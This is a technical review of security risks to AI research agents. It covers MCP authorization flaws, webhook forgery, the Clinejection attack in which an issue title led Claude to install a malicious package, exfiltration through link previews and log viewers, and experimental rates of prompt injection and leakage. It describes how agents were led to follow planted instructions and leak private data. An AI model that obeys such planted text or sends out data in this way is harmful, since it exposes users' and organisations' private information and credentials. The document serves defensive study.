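Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the application records which authorization server it is about to use, then compares this record with the issuer named in the response before sending the authorization code anywhere. The check gives no protection when an honest server leaves its name out, and the specification only recommends that servers include it. A future version should require them to.

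*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes the July changes to lessons from audience confusion and confused-deputy failures. Authorization as a whole is still optional in MCP, and the new rules protect users only once developers adopt them. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said support was still rolling out across its products.

### A login address that ran commands

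Like the mix-up attack, CVE-2025-6514 arises because an application trusts a hostile server's responses. The flaw was in mcp-remote, which connects AI applications to remote MCP servers. During login, the server tells mcp-remote which address to open in the user's browser. JFrog's *Critical mcp-remote RCE vulnerability* explains that a hostile server could send a specially crafted address that made the user's computer run the attacker's command when mcp-remote tried to open it.

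This let the attacker into the computer before the user had logged in or approved anything. JFrog's advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected, rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10, and links to the fix. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) includes an assessment from 9 July 2025 by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded no exploitation. The flaw became public that same day, so the assessment is weak evidence about later attacks.

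Under current Model Context Protocol guidance, developers should accept only ordinary web addresses for login and never open them through a command shell. Either rule addresses this kind of flaw without involving user consent or token handling.

### Flaws on working MCP servers

Zhou and colleagues measured how real MCP servers handle authentication. They used search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidates, then contacted each one and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed tokens or keys.

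Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was an internal customer database that its owner had exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

The researchers then tested 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

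| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register an application with any return address | 114 |
| The server doesn't enforce PKCE, or accepts a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts an application that never registered | 12 |
| The server uses PKCE with the AI application but not with the service behind it | 12 |
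| An attacker can change a return address stored inside the state value | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
| The state value is missing or predictable | 3 |

These figures add up to 335, although the paper gives a total of 325 flaws. The way the researchers chose the servers matters more than this discrepancy. They tested only servers that offered automatic registration, because they could not test the others at scale, and they excluded 316 servers that they could not reach because of strict company access controls. The 119 servers therefore probably include a higher share with open registration, and perhaps a lower share with careful operators, than MCP as a whole.

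The most common entry may also not always be a flaw, because automatic registration exists to let unknown applications connect, and the user can still refuse on the consent page. But users can hardly judge a request if the page hides the return address, where the code will be sent. Since 114 servers accept any return address and 72 hide it, at least 67 do both.

Some combinations of flaws allow a complete account takeover. One server, which gave AI applications access to documents and projects in a workspace, accepted a substituted return address and didn't require PKCE. If a victim followed an attacker's link and approved the request, the attacker could receive the authorization code and exchange it for a token. This flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-69898. The researchers tested the attack with their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

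The study led to nine CVE numbers, seven of them for open registration. Several vendors acknowledged the reports, but the paper doesn't state how many of the 119 servers are now fixed or how many were vulnerable to the full shared-identity attack. It found that 81 of the 119 connect to another service on the user's behalf, which is only one of the conditions for that attack.

The flaw found in every tested MCP server reflects less badly on MCP because ordinary OAuth services also do poorly. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) examined a service that links other online services through simple rules and found 4 of 297 connections open to return-address attacks.

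### Scopes wider than the task

A correctly issued token can also carry too much authority. IFTTT, the service in the 2017 study, obtained one token for each service a user connected. That token had enough permissions to run every rule IFTTT supported for that service, even if the user wanted only one.

MCP now lets an AI application start with a few scopes. If a later request needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes, which the application can then ask the user to approve. Someone who steals a token early on gets only the access the agent has needed so far.

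The rules still leave a large gap when the server doesn't specify at the start which scopes a request needs, because the application should then ask for every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol describes this behaviour as the source of over-powerful tokens when the list is too broad. Its reason for the rule is that a general-purpose application can't judge which scopes it needs, whereas the user and the authorization server can decide during consent. But a user who has just asked for a market report is unlikely to judge a list of unfamiliar permissions much better than the application. The protection therefore depends on the server's developer keeping the list short.

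Scopes also accumulate, because an application that asks for an additional scope is supposed to repeat the ones it requested before so that earlier tasks keep working. An agent that once needed to edit a single file may then keep permission to edit through months of research that only requires reading.

### What a correctly issued token cannot prevent

None of the fixes described here would have stopped ShadowLeak, because the agent's access to Gmail was valid. Audience binding and the ban on token passthrough control where a token can go, but they don't control where the agent sends the text it reads with that token. Narrow scopes limit the damage, but ShadowLeak needed only read access.

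Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* makes a related criticism of six authorization changes in the July 2026 version, which all strengthen the exchange between one OAuth client and one authorization server. Tigera is a vendor with an interest in pointing out remaining gaps, but its description fits the published rules. They govern whether an application may contact a server, but not why it does so.

Companies can make the consent decision for their employees. An MCP extension that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced as stable lets them approve servers centrally, so the servers are already connected when employees first log in. Employees then have fewer consent pages to judge, but their agents may start with connections that the employees didn't choose and that a particular task doesn't need.

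Applications that request more scopes during a task give attackers another opening. An instruction planted in an email could lead an agent to attempt something its token doesn't allow, and the application would then ask the user to extend the access. The request would come from an application the user trusts, in the middle of a task the user started. Zenity's victim approved access to Google Drive in a similar situation. The consent page would correctly name the application and the scopes, but it would not show the email that prompted the request.

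## Attacks through webhooks and other automatic requests

An OAuth flow usually pauses at a consent page, where a person can refuse. A webhook message goes straight from one program to another, and the receiving program's code alone determines whether to act on it.

### Checking that a message is genuine

When a research run finishes, OpenAI sends a short message to the web address that the developer registered. According to OpenAI's *Webhook Events*, the message contains the type of event, the time, and identifiers for the event and for the model's response. It doesn't include the report, so the developer's program uses the response identifier and its own API key to collect the report from OpenAI.

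The address has to be open to the public internet, so anyone who learns it can send a message that looks the same. OpenAI therefore signs its messages according to Standard Webhooks, an open specification that Google also uses for its Gemini models. The check works as follows:

1. When the developer registers an address, OpenAI displays a signing secret once. The developer stores it on the receiving server.
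2. For each message, OpenAI joins a message identifier, a timestamp and the body into one string, with full stops between them.
3. OpenAI computes a code from this string and the secret, and sends the code along as the signature.
4. The receiver builds the same string from the identifier, timestamp and body that arrived, computes the code with its own copy of the secret, and compares the two.
5. If they match, the receiver checks that the timestamp is recent and that it hasn't already handled a message with this identifier.

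The code is an HMAC, defined as HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m)), where m is the string, H is the hash function SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and K₁ and K₂ are two fixed variations of the secret K. Without K, nobody can feasibly compute the right code for a new message, and any change to the string produces a different code.

| Missing part | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Signature | Forge a message announcing a run that never took place |
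| Body in the signed string | Intercept a genuine message and substitute another response identifier |
| Timestamp check | Resend a captured message months later |
| Identifier check | Resend a captured message within the permitted few minutes |

A replayed message passes the signature check because it is an exact copy of a genuine one. Svix, a webhook company that helped create the specification, says receivers commonly reject messages more than five minutes old. OpenAI's Python library uses the same limit by default, according to the copy of its documentation in Tessl's *Webhooks*. Developers have to handle repeated identifiers themselves. OpenAI retries failed deliveries for up to 72 hours and occasionally sends duplicates, so a program that must not act twice on one event should remember identifiers for at least three days.

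Small programming mistakes can break the signature check. Zapier's *Verify signatures* warns developers to use the request body exactly as it arrived, because parsing the data and writing it out again may change a few bytes and cause a genuine message to be rejected. Comparing the received signature with the expected one should also take the same time wherever they differ. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to work out a valid signature piece by piece from tiny differences in response time.

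OpenAI's short webhook messages limit what a forger can do. The receiving program fetches the report from OpenAI, so a forger can't supply a false one, as they could if a service put the whole report in the message. However, someone who knows a genuine response identifier could make the program act on the same report repeatedly.

ngrok, a networking company, studied 100 webhook providers and found that more than two-thirds used HMAC but only 30% had controls against replay. Its survey is undated and covers webhooks in general, not research agents.

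### Three n8n triggers that accepted forged events

n8n is a platform on which users connect online services into automatic workflows, some of which include AI models. A workflow can start when another service sends a webhook. In 2026 n8n disclosed that three of these triggers had never verified signatures.

n8n's trigger for the payment company Stripe created and stored a signing secret but didn't use it to verify incoming requests. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-21894* (2026), anyone who knew the trigger's address could send a fake payment event and start the workflow. The triggers for GitHub and for Zendesk, a customer-support service, had the same weakness. n8n fixed the Stripe trigger in version 2.2.2. Corgea's *n8n* lists 1.123.15 and 2.5.0 as the fixed versions for GitHub, and GitLab's *GHSA-38c7-23hj-2wgq* (2026) lists 1.123.18 and 2.6.2 for Zendesk.

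These advisories concern automation in general and don't describe an attack on an agent. But if a workflow passed each new support ticket to a research agent, someone without a Zendesk account could forge a ticket, write all of its contents and start the agent.

The Stripe trigger's remaining protection was a long random identifier in its address, which served as a password. An address is a poor password because it is sent with every message. Svix says webhook addresses end up in logs, configuration files, browser histories and error trackers, and n8n users with access to the workflow could read this one. A signing secret never leaves the two servers after setup, so a leaked address alone doesn't let anyone forge a message.

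Signatures wouldn't have stopped a more serious n8n flaw. *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) estimates that it affected 100,000 servers. The flaw was in how n8n processed incoming web forms. An attacker could read files on the server and sometimes run code there, which could expose any OAuth tokens stored there. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) notes that the server needed a form that accepted uploads without checking their type, so fewer servers were probably open to attack than estimated. n8n released the fix on 18 November 2025 and published its advisory on 7 January 2026.

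### When a genuine event carries hostile text

A valid signature proves that Zendesk sent a ticket and that nobody has changed it since. But the customer who wrote the ticket may have included instructions for an AI agent.

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, set up an agent on GitHub to sort incoming issues, which are public reports of bugs and other problems. Each new issue started a run of Anthropic's Claude, which had the issue's title in its prompt and permission to run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. GitHub itself started the runs in response to genuine events, so no forgery was involved.

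Security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described an attack that began with a single issue:

1. The title directs Claude to install a software package before it continues.
2. The package runs the attacker's code on the machine that is hosting the agent.
3. The code fills a storage area, which Cline's nightly release process also uses, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub discards the genuine files to make room, and the code puts altered files in their place.
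4. The nightly release loads the altered files. They run with access to the credentials for publishing Cline and send these to the attacker.

The agent had only limited permissions on Cline's GitHub project. The attack worked because the agent could run commands on a machine that shared storage with a more privileged process.

When Khan tested the first steps on his own copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. He doesn't say how many attempts he made. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no substantive answer. After he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

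However, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Cline says that the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data, and that the company has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

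It is well established that the token was stolen, but less certain how. Khan found signs of altered files in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline built from public records, lists a series of test issues that an account named "glthub-actions" opened and closed over a period ending on 31 January. Khan considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but said he couldn't be sure.

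Cline's agent worked on software, not research, but ChatGPT Work is exposed in the same way when an incoming Gmail message starts a task. ChatGPT Work does ask the user before some actions, whereas Cline's agent could run commands without asking.

### How common the exposure is on GitHub

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for similar arrangements in 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted components. Their software traced how text that outsiders can write reaches an agent's prompt, and which commands then use the agent's answer. It flagged 519 cases, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows. They reported 187 previously unknown cases to maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 by publication.

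Some of these agents can do harm without tools. In one setup, the agent reads an issue and suggests labels, and an ordinary script applies whatever it suggests. An attacker who influences the agent's answer therefore also influences what the script does. A research agent whose report automatically updates a sales database would have the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues also examined the reusable components that developers use to build such workflows. Only 21 of 1,033 offered an explicit way to restrict who could start the AI. However, 301 of the components did not use a language model, so the neglect is somewhat less widespread than these figures suggest.

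A model may not obey an attacker's instructions even when they reach its prompt. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran each attack five times on real GitHub workflows that started an agent without human approval. Some attacks put instructions in an issue or in the description of a pull request. Others added a configuration file to the pull request, which the agent's software loaded as instructions from the project's owner. A selection of their results shows how much the route mattered.

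| Model | Successful attacks through issue or pull-request text | Successful attacks through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |

Newer models were better at resisting malicious instructions in ordinary text, but most still followed such instructions when they came from a file that the models' software presented as authoritative. A research agent's developers could make the same mistake by placing an incoming email in the part of the prompt reserved for their own instructions.

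Five failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. Khan's success with Opus 4.5, which Isbarov and colleagues didn't test, is another reason for caution.

One attack in the study succeeded against all four providers' agents because it only had to run up the owner's bill. Even if the model doesn't follow any planted instructions, the owner pays each time a stranger starts it. Running the agent only for trusted contributors blocked this attack and the other eight in that part of the study, but outside contributors then didn't get the automatic review the project had wanted to offer them.

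### Addresses that an attacker chooses

A service that sends webhooks is also at risk if its customers choose the destination address. In server-side request forgery, an attacker could register an address on the service's internal network, such as that of an administrative page that accepts requests from neighbouring servers without a password. The service would then send its notification to that page from inside the firewall. The attacker might not see the reply, but the request alone could change a setting. If the service gives customers a delivery log that shows replies, the attacker could read the reply there.

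Svix's *Webhook security 101* recommends egress filtering, which blocks outgoing requests to destinations the server has no reason to contact. The filter has to check the IP address when the server connects, because a domain's owner can point the domain at a public server during webhook registration and at an internal one later. An attacker can also register a public page that redirects to an internal address. OpenAI prevents this when it delivers webhooks by treating redirects as failures instead of following them.

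Attackers can also use webhooks to steal data. If an attacker changes the registered address, the service sends every later message, correctly signed, to the attacker. OpenAI's messages would reveal only identifiers, which are of little use without an API key, but a workflow that sends complete reports would expose their contents. An agent with a tool for sending webhooks might post private data to an address in a planted instruction, much as the agent in ShadowLeak opened such an address.

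The evidence for both risks is general guidance about webhooks, such as Hookmesh's warning about sending sensitive data to addresses that users can configure. It doesn't include a documented case of theft from a research agent.

### Link previews in chat applications

Chat applications such as Slack and Telegram fetch each link in a message to show its title and a picture. If an agent posts a link with private data in its address, that fetch sends the data to whoever runs the site, even if nobody clicks the link. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) credited Rehberger with pointing out this risk.

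*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed that OpenClaw was vulnerable in this way when used through Telegram with the default settings. A planted instruction only had to make the agent include the attacker's link in its answer. PromptArmor also set up a public test page where people can check other combinations of agent and chat app.

Developers can switch the previews off. OpenClaw has a setting for this in Telegram, and a program that posts to Slack can turn off the expansion of links and media. If a research agent posts finished reports to a company channel, the protection has to be in place before the report appears. OpenAI advises developers to screen the links in a report before opening them or passing them on to users, but screening them after the report is posted to Slack may be too late.

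### The OpenAI log viewer

A developer can trigger a similar leak just by investigating a suspicious answer. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrated this with a mock application for checking bank customers. The application combined a customer's financial details with web material that included planted instructions, and the model responded with an image whose address contained the customer's private data.

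The application used a second model to check each answer, and this model detected the problem and blocked the image. But when a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to investigate, the viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker. An application that strips images from answers or displays only plain text can leak data in the same way, because OpenAI's log keeps the original answer.

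The flaw affected logs for the Responses API, which developers also use to run deep research. PromptArmor didn't test a research agent, but its application, like a research agent, read private records alongside web pages. PromptArmor also found the problem in several of OpenAI's preview screens for building and testing agents. OpenAI tells developers to review their agents' tool calls and messages for signs of leaks, but doing so in the log viewer could have caused a leak.

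PromptArmor reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 17 November 2025. After four rounds of follow-up, Bugcrowd closed the report on 4 December as not applicable. OpenAI, which hadn't seen the original report, confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published it. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI reopened the case and said a fix was under way. PromptArmor's timeline ends there, so it is unclear whether OpenAI completed the fix.

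## Controlled experiments: how often agents are misled and how much they leak

Controlled experiments count failed attacks as well as successful ones, whereas the researchers who attacked ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot seldom counted failures. Researchers usually run these experiments on a substitute agent that they can run hundreds of times, instead of the product itself, and the rates depend heavily on the model, data and attacker they choose.

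### Private facts in ordinary search queries

An agent can leak private information even when nobody has planted text for it to read. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,001 chains of questions about synthetic company files and a fixed collection of web pages, where the answer to one question becomes part of the next. For example, the agent may first have to find in an internal file that traffic at a company called Lee's Market grew 15% in 2020. It then has to look up on the web the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%.

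In the researchers' illustration, the agent also searches the web twice for Lee's Market's traffic growth. Anyone who sees those two queries and a later one that mentions 15% can guess what the internal file said, even though no single query reveals it. Researchers call this the mosaic effect.

A language model played the role of an observer, such as a search provider or the maker of a browser extension. It received the agent's web queries in order, but not the company files, the agent's reasoning or its answers. It then tried to answer questions about the files and to state facts about the company without being given questions. A run counted as a leak if at least one of the model's guesses fully or partly matched an item on a list of private facts.

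With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 34.0% of runs leaked. About 43% of the model's web queries named the company and 17% contained a percentage, and the observer could often combine these details to infer private information. The researchers then trained the model only to answer more questions correctly. The share of chains it completed rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but leakage rose to 51.8%. The trained agent ran 7.4 web queries per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more information.

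These rates apply to tasks that Gurung and colleagues designed to encourage leaks. Only 790 of the 1,001 chains mix private and public sources, although an agent can also leak in a purely internal task by searching the web unnecessarily. The observer saw every query from one task and nothing else, which is easier than picking that task's queries out of many users' traffic. A more capable observer also inferred more. On the same 100 chains, the untrained model's measured leakage was 38.3% when StepFun-3.5-Flash guessed and judged, and 52.0% when Claude Opus 4.7 did.

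### What network traffic reveals

An internet provider can often see which sites an agent contacts, in what order and when, even though encryption normally hides the agent's search queries. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied how much these patterns reveal about users who run a research agent on their own computer.

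The attacker first collects or generates realistic research requests, runs an agent on them, and records the domains it visits for each request as a trace. The attacker uses these pairs of requests and traces to teach a language model to infer a request from its trace, then applies the model to a real user's traffic. A research agent visits 70 to 140 domains for one request in a short time, so its traffic is easy to distinguish from a person's browsing. If the domains include clinics and support forums for reproductive health, the subject of the request is fairly obvious.

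The attack recovered more than 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. This figure is a score on the researchers' own measure of similarity, not the share of prompts reconstructed word for word. From several sessions by the same user, the researchers inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, a set that included gender, religion and political ideology. Some of these users were synthetic personas. The attack still worked when the observer could see only 60% of the trace.

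Jeong and colleagues assume that the user has no VPN and that site names are visible when a connection opens. Their result applies mainly to local agents. ChatGPT's deep research fetches pages from OpenAI's servers, so the user's internet provider sees only a connection to ChatGPT. So a law firm that runs its own agent to keep client files away from an AI company may reveal what it is researching to its internet provider.

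### How often planted instructions work

OpenAI tested deep research against planted instructions before releasing it more widely in February 2025. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) lists two possible harms, a wrong answer and the theft of data, but its published tests cover only wrong answers. In those tests, OpenAI tried to make the agent output a phrase such as "access granted", give a random location, recommend a website, or do an unrelated translation.

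In OpenAI's tests, 30 of 986 text attacks (about 3%) succeeded before safeguards were added, and 1 of 985 succeeded afterwards. For multimodal attacks, successes fell from 18 of 161 (about 11%) to 1 of 181. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those it tested.

OpenAI said it did not allow deep research to "navigate to or construct arbitrary URLs", and it relied on this restriction to stop the agent from leaking data, for example by putting a user's API key in a web address. Less than four months later, Radware reported ShadowLeak, an attack in which the agent put an employee's name and address into a URL that the attacker had supplied. The restriction may have changed by then, or it may never have covered the tool that Radware used. The launch tests might have revealed the gap if they had included an attempt to exfiltrate data.

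Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested data theft in *Silent Egress*. They work at eBay, but they used a local agent built on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b. The user asked the agent to summarise a page that contained an instruction to send a secret to the attacker's server. The researchers put the instruction in the page title, the description used for link previews, the body, or the text of a link. A user may never see some of these, since an assistant often loads the title and description automatically.

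The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). It did so in 238 of 240 runs when the instruction called for a single request, and in 185 of 240 when the instruction called for splitting the secret into four pieces, probably because the model had more steps to get wrong. In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user looked harmless, so checking only the reply would have missed them. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with ordinary pages.

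The study counted any request to the server as a success, even if it carried no secret. This made little difference for single requests, because the first request contained the secret in 96.7% of runs. For the split secret, the study reports that part of it appeared in the first request in 26.3% of runs but somewhere in the first three requests in only 15.8%, which is impossible because the first request is one of the three. It is therefore unclear how often the attacker could recover a whole split secret.

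Lan and colleagues describe their setup as deliberately favourable to the attacker. The secret was already in the model's context, and the system prompt said little beyond how to use the tools. But they also call their rates a lower bound because the planted instructions were simple, and they suggest that larger models might be easier to mislead because they follow instructions better. In the GitInject tests on GitHub workflows, newer models resisted instructions in ordinary text more often than older ones did, so a rate from a small 2024-style model is a poor guide to current products.

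*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: planted instructions, misinformation, advertising, bias and harmful advice. In each case, the user asked an innocent question, and the researchers added one unreliable page, written by another model, after the five genuine results of the agent's first search. They ran each case three times, and a language model judged whether the agent's answer had the intended harmful effect.

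The highest overall attack success rate was 90.5%, against GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest kind of agent, which searches once with the user's exact words and then answers. The same model was misled less often in agents that could search further.

| Agent using GPT-4.1-mini | Planted instructions | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches once with the user's words | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
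| Chooses up to three searches itself | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| Deep research with up to three rounds | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

Planted instructions worked about one time in ten against the deep research agent, while misinformation still worked about three times in four. When the agent used GPT-5 and could choose its own searches, planted instructions never worked. The 90.5% figure is therefore not a success rate for prompt injection against deep research agents.

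Dong and colleagues also kept only cases in which the planted page had already misled an agent built on Qwen3-8B. This removed cases that could never work but raised the rates above what a random set of bad pages would produce. They were otherwise cautious, since each attack used only one page and they did not ask the model that wrote it to be persuasive.

### Instructions compared with invented criteria

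Luo and colleagues at Peking University found the same gap between instructions and misinformation in an experiment of 3,520 research runs. They invented five brands in each of 20 product categories and scored every product on four criteria. In each category, one product led on three criteria and was clearly the best. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third-best.

The agent searched a closed collection of generated pages, took notes, and chose new queries for three rounds before writing a report with a ranking. Each category had 18 ordinary pages in one version of the experiment and six in the other, which imitated a less discussed subject. The attacker could add three pages on separate domains but didn't know what the agent would search for.

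In the plain promotional attack, all three pages praised the target as the best product. In the injection attack, each of those pages also ended with a one-sentence request that AI assistants rank the target first.

The researchers' own attack, agenda seeding, gave the agent no instructions. It began with a buying guide that agreed with mainstream opinion about which products were best but said most reviewers had overlooked an important measure. For portable power stations, the researchers invented a "Transient Load Stability Index". The guide didn't mention the target. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explanation, claimed that the target scored far better than its rivals on this measure.

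| Attack | Target recommended, 18 ordinary pages | Target recommended, 6 ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Promotional pages | 0% | 6% |
| Promotional pages with an instruction | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Each percentage comes from 100 runs, pooled over Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. The instruction had no statistically significant effect compared with no attack. The agents read the promotional pages in every run and nearly always cited them, but the other sources outweighed them. With agenda seeding, no ordinary page contradicted the attacker's claims about the invented measure, because none discussed it.

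At least 96% of the reports in the agenda-seeding runs mentioned the invented measure, but the models varied widely in how often they recommended the target. In runs with few ordinary pages, Qwen recommended it 47.5% of the time, Kimi 30% and DeepSeek only 7.5%, although DeepSeek mentioned the measure in every report. A model that recognises advertising may still compare options on a measure the advertiser chose.

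The products and pages were artificial, and the search engine and agent were much simpler than commercial ones. Luo and colleagues present the result as proof that the attack can work, not as an estimate of how often it would succeed against commercial systems. A user who already knows which criteria matter would also be more likely to notice an unfamiliar one in the report.

### Why this does not contradict Radware's 100%

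Radware claimed that ShadowLeak succeeded every time, whereas a planted instruction changed at most 5% of recommendations in the Peking experiment. Both results can be correct because the attacks had different goals. The Peking instruction had to overturn a conclusion that most other pages supported. The ShadowLeak email had to make the agent open a URL, and nothing else in the inbox conflicted with that instruction.

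Radware also tuned its attack, and the 100% rate covers only the final wording of the email. The rate would have been lower if Radware had counted all its attempts. Luo and colleagues used a generic sentence in every category and did not adjust it for each model, so their rate might have been higher if they had kept rewriting it.

The systems and their access also differed. Radware attacked ChatGPT's deep research in the summer of 2025, when it was connected to Gmail and had a tool that could open the attacker's address. The Peking agent used three models from 2026 and could search only a closed collection. It had no private data, so it could not have leaked an email even if it had followed every instruction. The Peking result is therefore weak evidence about the safety of connected mail, as Radware's is about how easily an instruction can change a product recommendation.

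### How the agent's design changes the rate

With GPT-4.1-mini as the model throughout, the attack's success rate fell from 90.5% to 57.4%. Much of the improvement came from searching more. When Dong and colleagues let the tool-calling agent decide when to stop, the attack worked about 74% of the time whether they allowed three, six or nine searches. When they forced the agent to use its whole allowance, the rate fell from 49.9% with three searches to 36.7% with nine. The agent was then safer than the deep research agent under the same rule.

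However, the researchers added their unreliable page only to the first search, so later searches returned only genuine results. A real attacker's pages may also appear in later searches. *Breadcrumbing*, a study cited by Luo and colleagues, found that attacks succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could add an entry to the results of every query.

More searching can help an attacker who plants an idea for the agent to follow up. In the Peking experiment, agents searched for the invented measure in 72% of agenda-seeding runs with 18 ordinary pages per category. When the researchers limited Qwen and DeepSeek to one round of searching, the share of runs that recommended the target fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, but there were too few runs to be confident of this difference.

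In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared eight agent designs, all running Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave each agent 91 general-knowledge questions that required it to combine several facts, and applied 14 classes of attack over several turns of conversation. The attacker could write to any channel through which the agent received outside information, such as web pages, tool results, shared memory and messages from other agents.

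The researchers counted a security breach when the log showed that an agent had crossed a boundary, for example by calling a forbidden tool, treating an outsider's text as an authorised instruction, or saving a changed goal in its memory. They counted a wrong answer only if they could trace it to the attacker's text. Two reviewers classified the ambiguous cases separately and largely agreed.

AutoGPT had the highest average break rate, 51%, and LangGraph the lowest, 29%. The two designs built for research, Deep-Researcher and Open-Researcher, fell between them at 39% and 36%. Attacks that ran up the owner's bill were the most successful class, at 62%. Authorization confusion, in which an agent acts under the wrong identity or permissions, followed at 54%. Attacks that relied mainly on the wording of a prompt stayed below 20%.

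These figures are hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper, which marks an agent as exposed to a class of attack if the attack caused a break in at least 30% of runs. All eight agents are marked as exposed to direct prompt injection, yet the paper reports a rate below 20% for prompt-based attacks. Only CrewAI is marked as exposed to authorization confusion. Even if CrewAI broke in every run and each of the other seven agents in just under 30% of runs, the average would be below 39%, but the paper reports 54%.

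Puppala and colleagues also changed parts of two agents and repeated the tests. Removing permanent memory reduced breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. This comparison is better evidence that design matters than the disputed averages are, because it changes one feature of the same agent.

### From one attempt to many

A low success rate can still be dangerous for an agent that encounters many attacks. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 100, this is about 63%.

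The 100 attempts here count only hostile pages. Suppose one page in 100 is hostile and the agent reads 100 pages for each report. It then reads about one hostile page per report, so the chance of a successful attack is about 1% per report. The chance of at least one successful attack reaches 63% only after about 100 reports. A company with hundreds of employees might produce that many in a day, while a single user might take a year.

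Most of the experiments place a hostile page or message in front of the agent every time, so they don't measure how often an agent would encounter one on its own. Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 highly ranked search results and judged 4.3% to be from content farms or similar low-quality sites. This figure doesn't measure how often agents encounter attacks either, because a low-quality site doesn't necessarily contain one.

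Small tests also can't rule out low success rates that matter over many attempts. In one test in its system card, OpenAI recorded no successes in 197 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 78%.

Attempts stop being independent when they share a cause of success or failure. If an attacker puts the same sentence on 100 pages, a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again. Suppose the sentence has a 2% chance of working against half of all users' agents and no chance against the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on one user's agent, the chance of at least one success is about 43%, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. If the sentence always works on one agent in 100 and never on the others, that chance stays at 1% however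 many times the attacker tries.

An attacker who learns from failures, as Radware did when it rewrote its email, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. One success can also lead to others within a single research run, because a planted idea may send the agent to more of the attacker's pages. If a vendor notices early attempts and blocks later ones, the attacker may succeed less often than predicted.

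### Simulated tools instead of real accounts

None of these experiments was designed to test a real OAuth token, a logged-in session cookie or a webhook. The next table lists what they used instead.

| Experiment | What the agent worked with | Private data at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Gurung and colleagues | Fixed web pages and synthetic company files | Invented business facts |
| Jeong and colleagues | Public websites visited by a local agent | Research requests and users' traits |
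| OpenAI (2025) | Content with planted instructions | None; the attacks changed only the answer |
| Lan and colleagues | A test page and a tool for web requests | A secret placed in the prompt |
| Dong and colleagues | Real search results and one generated page | None |
| Luo and colleagues | A closed collection of generated pages | None |
| Puppala and colleagues | Simulated permissions, budgets and tool limits | None in the question-answering tasks |

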